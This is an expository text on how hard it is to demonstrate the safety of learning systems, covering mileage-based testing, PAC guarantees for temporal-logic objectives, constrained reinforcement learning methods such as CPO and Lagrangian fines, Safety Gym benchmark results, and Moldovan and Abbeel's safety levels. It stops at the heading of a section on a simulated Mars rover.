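In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, calculates that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record was consistent with a death rate as high as about 200 times the human one.

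The figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculate that, to estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would need to drive until 96 people had died. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two models from the car industry relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula for a record without failures. Kalra and Paddock do use the normal approximation for the larger figure, but they recommend it only when more than 30 failures are expected, and here the expected number is 96.

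A more serious objection is that nobody judges a car's safety by its mileage alone. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that no one would develop an autonomous vehicle without abundant precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. But the message also criticizes developers for still claiming great safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

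Littlewood and Strigini had worked out how much prior confidence matters. An observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, and then sees a system run for a time $t_0$ without failing, should put the chance that it runs for a further time $t$ at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

If an observer knows almost nothing about a robot's failure rate beforehand and sees it run without failure, the odds that it will complete another run of the same length without failure are even. After 100,000 steps without failure, the robot has about a 1 in 100 chance of getting through the next ten million. An observer with better prior knowledge can be more confident, but most of that confidence then comes from the prior knowledge. For example, testers who want a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must essentially believe the system meets that target before they begin.

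That belief could come from a training method that has worked before. If a method has produced ten safe robots out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the same kind of calculation gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next robot is safe. The remaining 1 in 12 chance that it is unsafe is far too high for a system that must almost never fail. The calculation also assumes that the new robot resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure similarity between software products.

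Faster testing helps only to a limited extent. Butler and Finelli consider a system that should fail in only one of every billion ten-hour missions. Observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. If the system made only one decision a day and each decision took a tenth of a second to test, one copy would need 1.3 years. But a flight controller makes ten or more decisions a second, so testing at that speed would save no time, and testers also have to check whether each decision was right. A robot's simulator may run much faster than the robot, but its results apply to the simulated building and may not hold in the real one.

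Redundancy is another possible way around this limit. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every action, and each is wrong once in a million decisions. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together about three times in a trillion decisions. At one decision a second, the system would have about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing per hour. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. Training several policies on the same experience is an obvious source of shared errors.

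An agent that learns from its failures will eliminate them more and more slowly, for a reason Littlewood and Strigini describe in software testing. Common faults show up early and testers fix them, which leaves the rare ones. By the 40th failure of one command-and-control system, testers had run the program for 22 times its estimated mean time between failures. By the 130th, the ratio was 70. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and then the clean record from before the fix no longer describes the program. Likewise, a learning agent changes its policy with every update, so its earlier record may not describe its current policy.

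Engineers still use statistical testing despite these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. A proof based on a model of the system doesn't require waiting for failures, but it depends on the model being right.

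### Probably approximately correct

Theorists of reinforcement learning ask a related question: how much experience does an agent need before one can promise that its policy is good? The standard form of such a promise is a *probably approximately correct* guarantee, or PAC guarantee. Let $V^{\pi}$ be how well policy $\pi$ meets the objective and $V^{*}$ the best that any policy could do. After $N$ samples of the environment, the agent outputs a policy $\hat\pi$, and the guarantee is

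$$\Pr\left(V^{\hat\pi} \ge V^{*}-\varepsilon\right) \ge 1-\delta.$$

"Approximately" refers to the tolerance $\varepsilon$ (unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ of $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration). "Probably" refers to the failure probability $\delta$, the chance of drawing a misleading sample. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the agent has at least a 95 per cent chance of learning a policy within one percentage point of the best.

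The designer must be able to calculate $N$ in advance from $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. $N$ must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent does not know them. Such guarantees exist for the usual reward objectives, in which later rewards count for less or the task ends after a fixed number of steps.

A safety rule such as "never enter the storeroom" has no end date. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies rules like this one, written in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The agent has to maximise the probability of satisfying a given formula. Some formulas are *finitary*, which means that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has satisfied them. "Stay out of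 the storeroom for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but "never enter the storeroom" is not, because an agent that has stayed out so far could still enter it later.

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL objective has a PAC guarantee in every environment if and only if its formula is finitary. The formula "never reach state $q$" is not finitary, so no finite number of samples is enough to give that guarantee in all environments.

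### Two buttons

The proof uses two small MDPs, which can be pictured as buildings. In each, the robot starts in a lobby $g$ and must press one of two buttons at every step. Usually nothing happens. In building 1, each press of the left button sends the robot to its dock $h$ with probability $p$, and each press of the right button sends it to the storeroom $q$ with the same probability. Once in the dock or the storeroom, the robot cannot leave. In building 2, the effects of the buttons are swapped.

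A robot that knows which building it is in can avoid the storeroom by always pressing the button for the dock. Otherwise, it has to press buttons to find out which building it is in, and a single trip to either the dock or the storeroom is enough to tell. The chance of seeing such a trip in $N$ presses is at most $1-(1-p)^N$, the same formula as for the falling robot. If $p$ is one in a billion, a robot that makes a million presses will learn which building it is in only about once in a thousand attempts.

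Without such a trip, the data look the same in both buildings, and the robot can only guess. No cautious compromise is available. If it keeps pressing, it eventually leaves the lobby, and under any policy its chances of reaching the dock in the two buildings add up to 1. So a policy that is close to perfect in one building is close to useless in the other. In at least one building, a robot that has seen no trip will choose a bad policy at least half the time. A PAC guarantee therefore requires

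$$\tfrac12(1-p)^N \le \delta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the robot needs at least about 2,300 samples if $p$ is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, the designer can't choose a sample size that is always enough.

The storeroom causes no harm during this training. The theorem holds even if the agent can return to the start at any time and try any action in any state directly, as in a perfect simulator. So the ramp argument shows that learning can be dangerous, while the two-button example shows that even harmless learning can produce a dangerous policy.

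Yang and colleagues extend the result to every formula that is not finitary. They first show that each such formula has either a behaviour that satisfies it if continued forever but could change at any time and violate it, or a behaviour that violates it if continued forever but could still change and satisfy it. They then relabel the states of a slightly larger pair of MDPs so that satisfying the formula means reaching $h$.

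They also tested 15 algorithms, which combined five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning methods. In the two-button environment they set $p$ at five values from 0.1 down to 0.001 and gave the algorithms between 10 and 100,000 samples. A run counted as a success if the learned policy was within 0.1 of the best. For each $p$, the success rate rose from zero to nearly one as the samples increased, but the number needed for a 90 per cent success rate grew steeply as $p$ fell. A grid world with traps gave similar results. The experiments show that these algorithms do learn if they get enough samples, but a user who doesn't know $p$ in a new environment can't tell from the results how many samples are enough.

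### What restores a guarantee

The simplest remedy is to promise safety for a limited time. Suppose the robot has to avoid the storeroom for 1,000 presses, and a one percentage point risk is tolerable. If $p$ is below 1 in 100,000, pressing the wrong button all 1,000 times has less than a 1 per cent chance of leading to the storeroom, so a wrong guess is acceptable. If $p$ is higher, 300,000 samples have at least a 95 per cent chance of revealing which button is which. The designer can therefore set the number of samples without knowing $p$.

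The guarantee ends after press 1,000, and lengthening it is expensive. For a horizon of $H$ steps, with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, Yang and colleagues cite a general bound on the samples that grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

$$\frac{|S||A|H^3}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{|S|^2|A|H^4}{\varepsilon}.$$

With 100 states, four actions, 1,000 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the upper bound is about $4 \times 10^{18}$ samples. An agent may need far fewer, but nobody could collect enough to rely on the bound. Doubling the horizon multiplies the larger term by sixteen. Tracking whether the agent has satisfied a complicated formula also adds states, and in the worst case their number grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length.

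Another remedy is to give the distant future less weight. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that a PAC guarantee exists whenever an objective is *uniformly continuous*. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for any tolerance, there is a horizon $H$ such that any two histories that agree for the first $H$ steps get scores within that tolerance of each other. Discounted reward meets this condition. "Never enter the storeroom" does not, because two histories can agree for any number of steps and still get scores of 1 and 0. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not prove that an objective is unlearnable.

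Discounting gives late accidents little weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall at step 500 counts less than 1 per cent as much as a fall now. The 2023 paper also covers a variant of linear temporal logic (LTL) in which each operator expires after a random time. An agent can learn a "never" rule in this variant with a guarantee, but the rule then forbids the event only until it expires.

Designers can instead keep the unlimited objective and assume something about the environment. A 2014 method by Brázdil and colleagues requires them to know the smallest nonzero transition probability. If the robot's designers know that every possible event has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening when the robot takes the relevant action, then 30,000 tries of that action will reveal any particular event with 95 per cent confidence. This minimum is hard to know because experience can't rule out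 an event with a probability of one in a billion until the agent has taken the action about three billion times, so the assumption has to come from physics, engineering or some other source. Another 2014 method, by Fu and Topcu, requires designers to know how long the environment takes to settle into a steady pattern, which is also generally unknown.

Finally, an algorithm can report how good a guarantee it achieved. A method by Ashok and colleagues (2019) runs for a set time and returns a policy and the $\varepsilon$ it can guarantee. The method requires no extra knowledge, but $\varepsilon$ may be 1, in which case the policy could be as bad as possible.

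### Testing a policy before release

For many purposes, a policy only needs to meet a stated limit, even if it is far from the best. Thomas and colleagues designed their *Seldonian algorithms* for this weaker requirement. The user defines a measure $g(\pi)$ that is zero or less when policy $\pi$ is acceptable, and chooses a failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm must return an unacceptable policy with probability at most $\delta$. If it does not have enough evidence that a policy is acceptable, it returns "No Solution Found".

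It divides the recorded data into two parts, uses one to choose a candidate policy and keeps the other for a safety test. From the held-out part it calculates $n$ independent estimates of $g$, with average $\bar g$ and standard deviation $s$. In the version based on Student's $t$-test, the algorithm releases the candidate only if

$$\bar g+\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\,t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\le 0,$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ is a value from the $t$ distribution, about 1.65 for large $n$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The second term is a safety margin that shrinks as the data grow.

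Suppose the robot may bump into people on at most 5 per cent of deliveries, and the held-out data contain 30 bumps in 1,000 deliveries. Then $\bar g = 0.03-0.05 = -0.02$ and the margin is about 0.009, so the robot passes. The $t$-test assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality needs only a known range for the estimates, and replaces the margin with

$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

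where $b$ is the width of the range. With $b = 1$ the margin is 0.039 and the same robot fails. It would need about 3,700 deliveries with the same bump rate to pass.

The choice of test is critical for rare harms. If the held-out data contain no falls in 1,000 deliveries, the standard deviation is zero, so the $t$-test adds no margin for error and the robot passes even if the limit is one fall in a billion deliveries. By the rule of three, its fall rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000. The normal approximation fails because the sample contains no falls. An exact test avoids this error, but it needs about three billion deliveries without a fall to support a limit of one in a billion.

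Separating the data used to select a policy from the data used to test it matters because the search can pick a policy that did well by chance. If a developer tests 20 unacceptable candidates, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The same thing can happen when a developer keeps revising a failed candidate and retesting it on the same held-out data.

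The data often come from an older policy, since the test is meant to judge the new one before anyone uses it. *Importance sampling* corrects for the difference by multiplying each recorded result by how much more or less likely the new policy was to choose the same actions. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of 20 recorded actions, that one episode gets a weight of about a million, and the estimate becomes very unstable. The correction also fails for actions the old policy never took. For example, records from a robot that always avoided a ramp contain no evidence about what happens on it.

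The test also assumes that future episodes come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so it can pass an unsafe policy if the building changes after the test or if somebody has tampered with the data. Even an accurate record from a stable building may not apply elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and in 1993 they knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from a measurement made in another. A robot that passed in one office would need to be tested again with held-out deliveries from the next office.

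## What does a limit on expected cost promise?

A designer can test a finished policy against a limit on bumps, or build the limit into the training. In a constrained MDP with reward $r_t$ and cost $c_t$ at step $t$ of a $T$-step episode, the agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right]\le d.$$

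The designer chooses the limit $d$ and decides which events have a cost.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed limiting expected cost as the standard framework for safe exploration. A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each harmful event, but nobody knows beforehand which penalty will produce an acceptable amount of harm. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a wide circle and penalized for leaving a safe area. With a penalty of 1 the robot incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. With a cost limit, the designer chooses how much harm is acceptable and the algorithm finds the penalty.

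However, the limit applies only to the average. Suppose the delivery robot has a cost of 1 for every second it presses against a person, an episode is one day, and the limit $d$ is 25. A robot that touches nobody for 99 days and then pins somebody to a wall for 2,500 seconds (nearly 42 minutes) on the 100th has an average cost of 25 and meets the limit. So does a robot that presses against people for 25 seconds every day. If the first robot delivers more parcels, training will favor its policy.

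The limit still bounds how often very costly days can occur. Costs are never negative, so by Markov's inequality the chance of a day that costs at least $k$ times the limit is at most $1/k$. With a limit of 25 seconds, at most one day in a hundred can cost 2,500 seconds or more. For a harm that can happen only once per episode, such as a fall that ends it, a separate limit can be set with each fall costing 1. A limit of 0.001 then keeps the probability of a fall to at most one in a thousand, while a limit of 25 would allow a fall every day.

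Achiam and colleagues apply the limit to discounted costs, which weakens the promise further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that touches nobody for the first 138 steps and then presses against somebody at every step forever has a total discounted cost just under 25.

### Stricter limits

Write $C$ for the total cost of an episode. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that $C$ reaches some threshold $b$:

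$$\Pr(C\ge b)\le\alpha.$$

With $b=100$ and $\alpha=0.005$, the robot with one terrible day in a hundred fails, but a robot with one in 200 passes, even if contact on that day lasts ten hours instead of 42 minutes. Another version limits the probability of entering any unsafe state during the episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call it hard to solve directly. Some researchers instead limit the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step.

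*Conditional value at risk* takes the severity of bad episodes into account. It is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, and the constraint is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_x\left\{x+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,C-x)\right]\right\}\le d.$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, the worst five of the robot's hundred days cost 2,500 in total, or 500 on average, so it fails a limit of 25. It would pass if its bad day cost no more than 125. But the limit still applies to an average, so a robot that pins somebody for 1,250 seconds one day in a thousand also passes. *TRC* (2023) develops a training method based on this kind of limit.

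A designer can also set a limit for every state:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[c(s,a)\right]\le d\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

This prevents the agent from making up for a dangerous place by being careful elsewhere, but it still averages over the actions the policy might take. With $d=0.1$, the robot can have a 10 per cent chance of touching somebody at every step, or an expected 100 contacts in 1,000 steps. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims to meet limits in each state with high probability. A proposed update can still break those limits because of approximation errors, so the algorithm checks each update and shortens it if necessary.

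*Almost-sure* limits must hold with probability 1. They can apply to the whole episode or to each step:

$$\Pr(C\le d)=1\qquad\text{or}\qquad \Pr\left(c(s_t,a_t)\le d\right)=1\ \text{ for every } t.$$

The first rules out the terrible day but allows 25 seconds of contact every day. The second, with $d=0$, rules out all contact. Avoiding all contact may be impossible in a random environment. For example, if the robot has to cross a wet landing with a one in a thousand chance of slipping, no policy can meet a limit of zero slips with probability 1.

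### Raising the fine until the agent complies

Lagrangian methods enforce a limit on expected cost by charging the agent a fine $\lambda$ for each unit of cost. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r_t\right]-\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t c_t\right]-d\right),$$

while the algorithm adjusts the fine. After each batch of episodes it calculates the average cost $\hat J_C$ and sets

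$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\left(0,\ \lambda_k+\rho\,(\hat J_C-d)\right),$$

where $\rho$ controls how fast the fine changes. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) compares this to raising the fine for collisions until a self-driving car no longer has too many.

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.01, the fine starts at zero and the robot's first batch has an average cost of 85. The fine rises to 0.6. If the next batch has an average cost of 65, the fine rises to 1.0. The fine rises only when the measured cost is over the limit, so a robot that starts out unsafe keeps breaking the limit until the fine is high enough to deter it. By then the fine may be so high that the robot becomes overcautious. The fine then falls, and the cost can rise past the limit again. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the algorithms it compared struggled to find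 a consistently safe policy because of oscillations near the limit.

Achiam and colleagues point out that this type of method guarantees compliance only for the policy it converges to. Starting with a fine of 1,000 kept their simplest robots within the limit, but it could greatly reduce the robots' reward. A high starting fine may also not work for long, because the fine falls while the agent behaves safely, and the agent may then learn a dangerous new behavior. Their four-legged robot roughly met its limit for about 350 updates, then learned to run and exceeded it.

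### Predicting the cost of the next policy

Achiam and colleagues designed *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) to keep every policy close to the limit during training. CPO first runs the current policy $\pi_k$ for a batch of episodes. From these it estimates the *advantage* $A(s,a)$ of each action, which is how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average in that state, and a corresponding $A_C(s,a)$ for cost. It then looks for a new policy that solves

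$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\left[A(s,a)\right]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\left[A_C(s,a)\right]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\kappa.$$

$J_C(\pi_k)$ is the current policy's expected discounted cost, and the left side of the first constraint predicts the new policy's cost. The second constraint keeps the new policy inside a *trust region*, where its average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current policy is at most $\kappa$.

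The prediction assumes that the new policy will visit the same states as often as the old one. That is roughly true if the policy changes little, but a robot that starts turning left more often will reach corridors it hardly knows. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,m}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $m$ is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\kappa=0.01$, this comes to $d+1{,}400m$. If costs are at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 100 anyway. So with $d=25$, the bound is uninformative unless $m$ is below about 0.05. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO's analysis, notes that such bounds loosen as the discount factor approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks too.

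Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would always meet the limit given exact values for all the quantities, but its steps would be too small to be practical. CPO gives up that guarantee to learn faster. It also approximates the reward and cost as linear and the divergence as quadratic, because solving the exact problem for a large neural network is impractical. Before accepting an update, it shortens the step until the estimated constraints hold. If no solution to the approximate problem meets the limit, it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost, but by then the policy has usually broken the limit.

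The proofs also leave out the error in estimating costs from a sample. Ray and colleagues updated their simpler robots' policies after every 30 episodes. In a batch that size, the delivery robot that has one terrible day in a hundred would have a 74 per cent chance of recording no contact. A Lagrangian method would then lower the fine, and CPO would calculate that the robot had its whole allowance of 25 left. If the batch did include a terrible day, its average cost would be at least 83.

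Few methods guarantee safety during training. Wachi and colleagues list 18 that learn by interacting with the environment under a limit on expected cost. By their account, one guarantees safety during training and five guarantee it only after convergence. The other twelve, including CPO and the best-known Lagrangian methods, have neither guarantee.

### Safety Gym

In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for comparing such methods. One of three robots had to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box while avoiding hazards that varied by environment, such as danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changed at random after each episode. Each step with an unsafe contact added 1 to the cost, and the limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

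Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms in 18 environments. Two were PPO and TRPO, standard algorithms that do not take costs into account. The others were CPO and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. For each algorithm, they divided the excess of its final cost over 25 by PPO's excess. On average, this ratio was 0.59 for CPO, 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.018 for TRPO-Lagrangian. If PPO's final cost in one environment was 85, a ratio of 0.59 would mean a final cost of about 60 for CPO. Keeping costs down reduced the Lagrangian methods' rewards. PPO-Lagrangian earned 24 per cent of PPO's reward and TRPO-Lagrangian 33 per cent, while CPO earned 78 per cent.

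This contradicted the 2017 results, in which CPO stayed close to its limits while a Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot them. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO and inferred that the new environments were harder. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that the 2017 version used as a safety margin, and they ran each experiment only three times. The ranking of the two methods seems to depend on the task. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), CPO stayed safe during training in a task with obstacles, while a Lagrangian-type method significantly exceeded the limit whether its fine started at 0 or 4.

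A low cost can also mean that the agent has learned very little. With the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian's normalised reward was zero. Meeting the limit throughout training still allows much unsafe contact. The Point and Car robots each trained for ten million steps, so a run that averaged a cost of exactly 25 per episode would have included 250,000 unsafe steps.

### How often current methods exceed the limit

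*Safety Gymnasium*, a 2023 successor to Safety Gym, added tasks with several agents and tasks that agents must learn from images. In the tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) selected from it, the actions that incur costs include touching or moving hazards, leaving safe regions and going too fast. A more recent benchmark, *CRAX* (2026), runs on graphics processors, which makes much longer tests practical. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues used it to train seven safe learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with 500 million steps per run and normally ten runs per setting. The cost limit was again 25 per episode, and the costs below are averages over the runs.

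| Method | How it handles cost | Final policy over the limit, out of 24 settings | Highest final cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjustable fine | 1 | 25.3 |
| FOCOPS | Limits the change per update, like CPO | 4 | 32.5 |
| PPO-PID | Adjustable fine with damping | 5 | 26.5 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows while the cost is too high | 7 | 29.0 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 10 | 36.3 |
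| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 12 | 418.0 |
| PPO-Sauté | Includes the remaining allowance in the state | 18 | 480.5 |

The methods exceeded the limit in 57 of 168 cases, or about a third. That count exaggerates the failures of the first five methods, since 20 of their 27 violations were by less than 2 units. Methods that target a cost of 25 will often land slightly above it, and the difference between 24.9 and 25.1 means little when results vary between runs. The violations by PPOCost and PPO-Sauté were much larger. An average just under the limit may include runs that exceeded it.

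PPO-Sauté's result is striking because its designers aimed for the stricter almost-sure limit, and Wachi and colleagues credit it with a guarantee after convergence. In additional tests on three tasks, some discounts on its cost allowance led it to exceed the limit, while others led it to meet the limit but earn little or negative reward on two of the tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, which met the limit most often, also failed to earn high rewards. On the hardest version of a task in which a six-legged robot must walk without putting certain feet down, five of the seven methods met the limit but earned almost no reward.

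Tomilin and colleagues also measured costs during training for four of the methods on the easiest level. In a task where a humanoid robot must walk without going too fast, all four ended within the limit, but three exceeded it during training. P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was more than 25, the size of the limit. FOCOPS stayed within the limit but barely learned to walk. In two tasks, pushing a block and moving in a circle, every method noticeably exceeded the limit during training. PPO-PID, whose damping is meant to stop the fine from overshooting, exceeded the limit by less than PPO-Lagrangian in every task where either exceeded it. In two other tasks, no method exceeded the limit, but even ordinary PPO ended within it.

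### The price of strict compliance

An agent needs much more data to guarantee that its final policy meets the limit exactly than to guarantee that it comes close. Suppose the final policy may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$ and earn $\varepsilon$ less than the best policy that complies. For a horizon of $H$ steps, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm that achieves this, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from a number of samples that grows as

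$$\frac{|S||A|H^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. This is the same rate as for an agent with no cost limit. With several limits, a similar bound in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) grows in proportion to their number.

If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, the number grows as

$$\frac{|S||A|H^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

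where $\zeta$ is the margin by which the most cautious policy can stay under the limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proved a matching lower bound for discounted costs, so in the worst case no algorithm can avoid the extra expense.

The agent has to aim below the limit to allow for errors in its estimates. It can always lower its cost by $\Delta$ by following the most cautious policy in a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes, which loses at most $H\Delta/\zeta$ in reward if rewards are at most 1 per step. To be sure of losing no more than $\varepsilon$, it must keep this safety margin to at most $\varepsilon\zeta/H$. It therefore has to estimate costs $H/\zeta$ times more precisely, which takes $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as many samples. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses a safety margin in the same way for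 tasks that never end, and its bound also grows as $1/\zeta^2$.

Suppose there are 1,000 steps and the limit is 25. If the most cautious policy has an expected cost of 0, $\zeta$ is 25 and strict compliance takes about 1,600 times as many samples, ignoring constants. If that policy has an expected cost of 24, $\zeta$ is 1 and the factor is about a million.

Strict compliance here still means compliance on average over episodes, so the robot could have its terrible day. The 2026 algorithm's final policy is also a mixture, which is a random choice among the policies from training. The mixture can meet the limit on average even if the policy chosen for a particular robot does not.

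## How is a safety level such as 98 per cent calculated, and when is it wrong?

A limit on expected cost applies to an average over many episodes. A robot on its first trip through a building needs a guarantee about that one trip, such as a 98 per cent chance of getting back to its dock. Moldovan and Abbeel call this probability the *safety level* and calculate it from the robot's beliefs about the building.

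The belief is a probability distribution over possible environments, each with its own transition probabilities $P$. The robot follows an outbound policy $\pi_o$ until someone recalls it at a random time, perhaps because its battery is low, and then follows a return policy $\pi_r$. An outbound policy is acceptable if there is a return policy for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\Pr\left(\text{the robot gets home}\mid P,\pi_o,\pi_r\right)\right]\ge p_{\text{safe}}.$$

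The safety level is an average over the possible environments, weighted by how probable the agent believes each one is. If a robot about to roll down a ramp believes it has a 0.98 probability of being able to climb back up, the trip has a safety level of 98 per cent. If only half of such ramps are in fact climbable, that figure is wrong even though it was calculated correctly from the robot's belief.

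The robot has to use the same return policy in every environment it considers possible. Suppose two passages lead away from the bottom of the ramp. One goes home and the other ends in a pit, and the robot has no idea which is which. A way home exists, but the robot has only an even chance of choosing it, so the trip's safety level is 50 per cent.

### Why the exact level is hard to compute

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that it is *NP-hard* in general to decide whether any policy with a given safety level exists. NP-hard problems are at least as difficult as a large class of puzzles for which nobody has found an efficient method. The proof starts from one of these puzzles, 3SAT. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three conditions such as "switch 4 is on" or "switch 7 is off", and the task is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies at least one condition in every clause.

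The proof turns the puzzle into a kind of building. The robot leaves its dock through a one-way door, and to return, it must pass through one stage for each clause. Each stage has three doors, and each door opens only if its condition holds. The robot assigns the same probability to every setting of the switches. It has a nonzero chance of getting home if and only if the puzzle has a solution. With 50 switches, there are about $10^{15}$ possible settings.

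The difficulty arises because one switch can control many doors, so the robot's uncertainty about one door is linked to its uncertainty about others. Moldovan and Abbeel can't assume there are no such links, since a robot can explore safely only if it can learn about places it has not visited from what it sees elsewhere. Finding a safe plan is easy, because a robot that never leaves its dock is always safe. The proof shows only that judging a particular trip is hard, and only at a safety level barely above zero.

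### Averaging away the uncertainty

A tempting shortcut is to replace all the possible environments with a single averaged one. Suppose the only way back from the bottom of the ramp is through a door that is either permanently unlocked or permanently locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, every push on the door works with probability one half. After six pushes, the predicted chance of getting through is

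$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^6\approx 98.4\text{ per cent},$$

and the trip passes a safety level of 98 per cent. But the real chance is 50 per cent, however many times the robot pushes.

The averaged model would be correct for a door that jams at random half the time. It is wrong here because it represents uncertainty about a fixed fact as chance that varies with each attempt. Moldovan and Abbeel use a similar example to show that average transition probabilities are not enough to determine safety. They criticise earlier methods, including the one by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, for relying on a best estimate of those probabilities and ignoring its uncertainty.

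Their own method keeps the averaged model, because a computer can solve a single MDP quickly, but charges a penalty for uncertainty. If $\bar P$ is the average of $P$ under the belief, the penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$u(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\max\left(0,\ \bar P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\right)\right].$$

The penalty is zero if the robot knows the transition probabilities exactly, even when the outcome is random. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the averaged model's chance of getting home, minus the penalties along the way, is never higher than the true chance under the belief.

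If the robot believes the door is unlocked with probability $p$, each push carries a penalty of $2p(1-p)$. The penalised chance $v$ of getting home from the door satisfies

$$v=p+(1-p)\,v-2p(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=1-2(1-p).$$

For $p=\tfrac12$ this gives 0, while the true chance is one half. The method is cautious, because in this example its estimate of the probability of failure is twice the true value. To pass a level of 98 per cent, the robot has to be 99 per cent sure that the door is unlocked. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in a grid world where one in five of the possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. The method counted this 20 per cent risk as 40 per cent.

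Planning now takes two manageable steps. The computer first finds the return policy with the highest penalised chance of getting home from each state. It then solves a constrained MDP to find the outbound policy that explores the most while keeping that chance above the safety level. After every move, the robot updates its belief and plans again.

### A simulated rover on Mars

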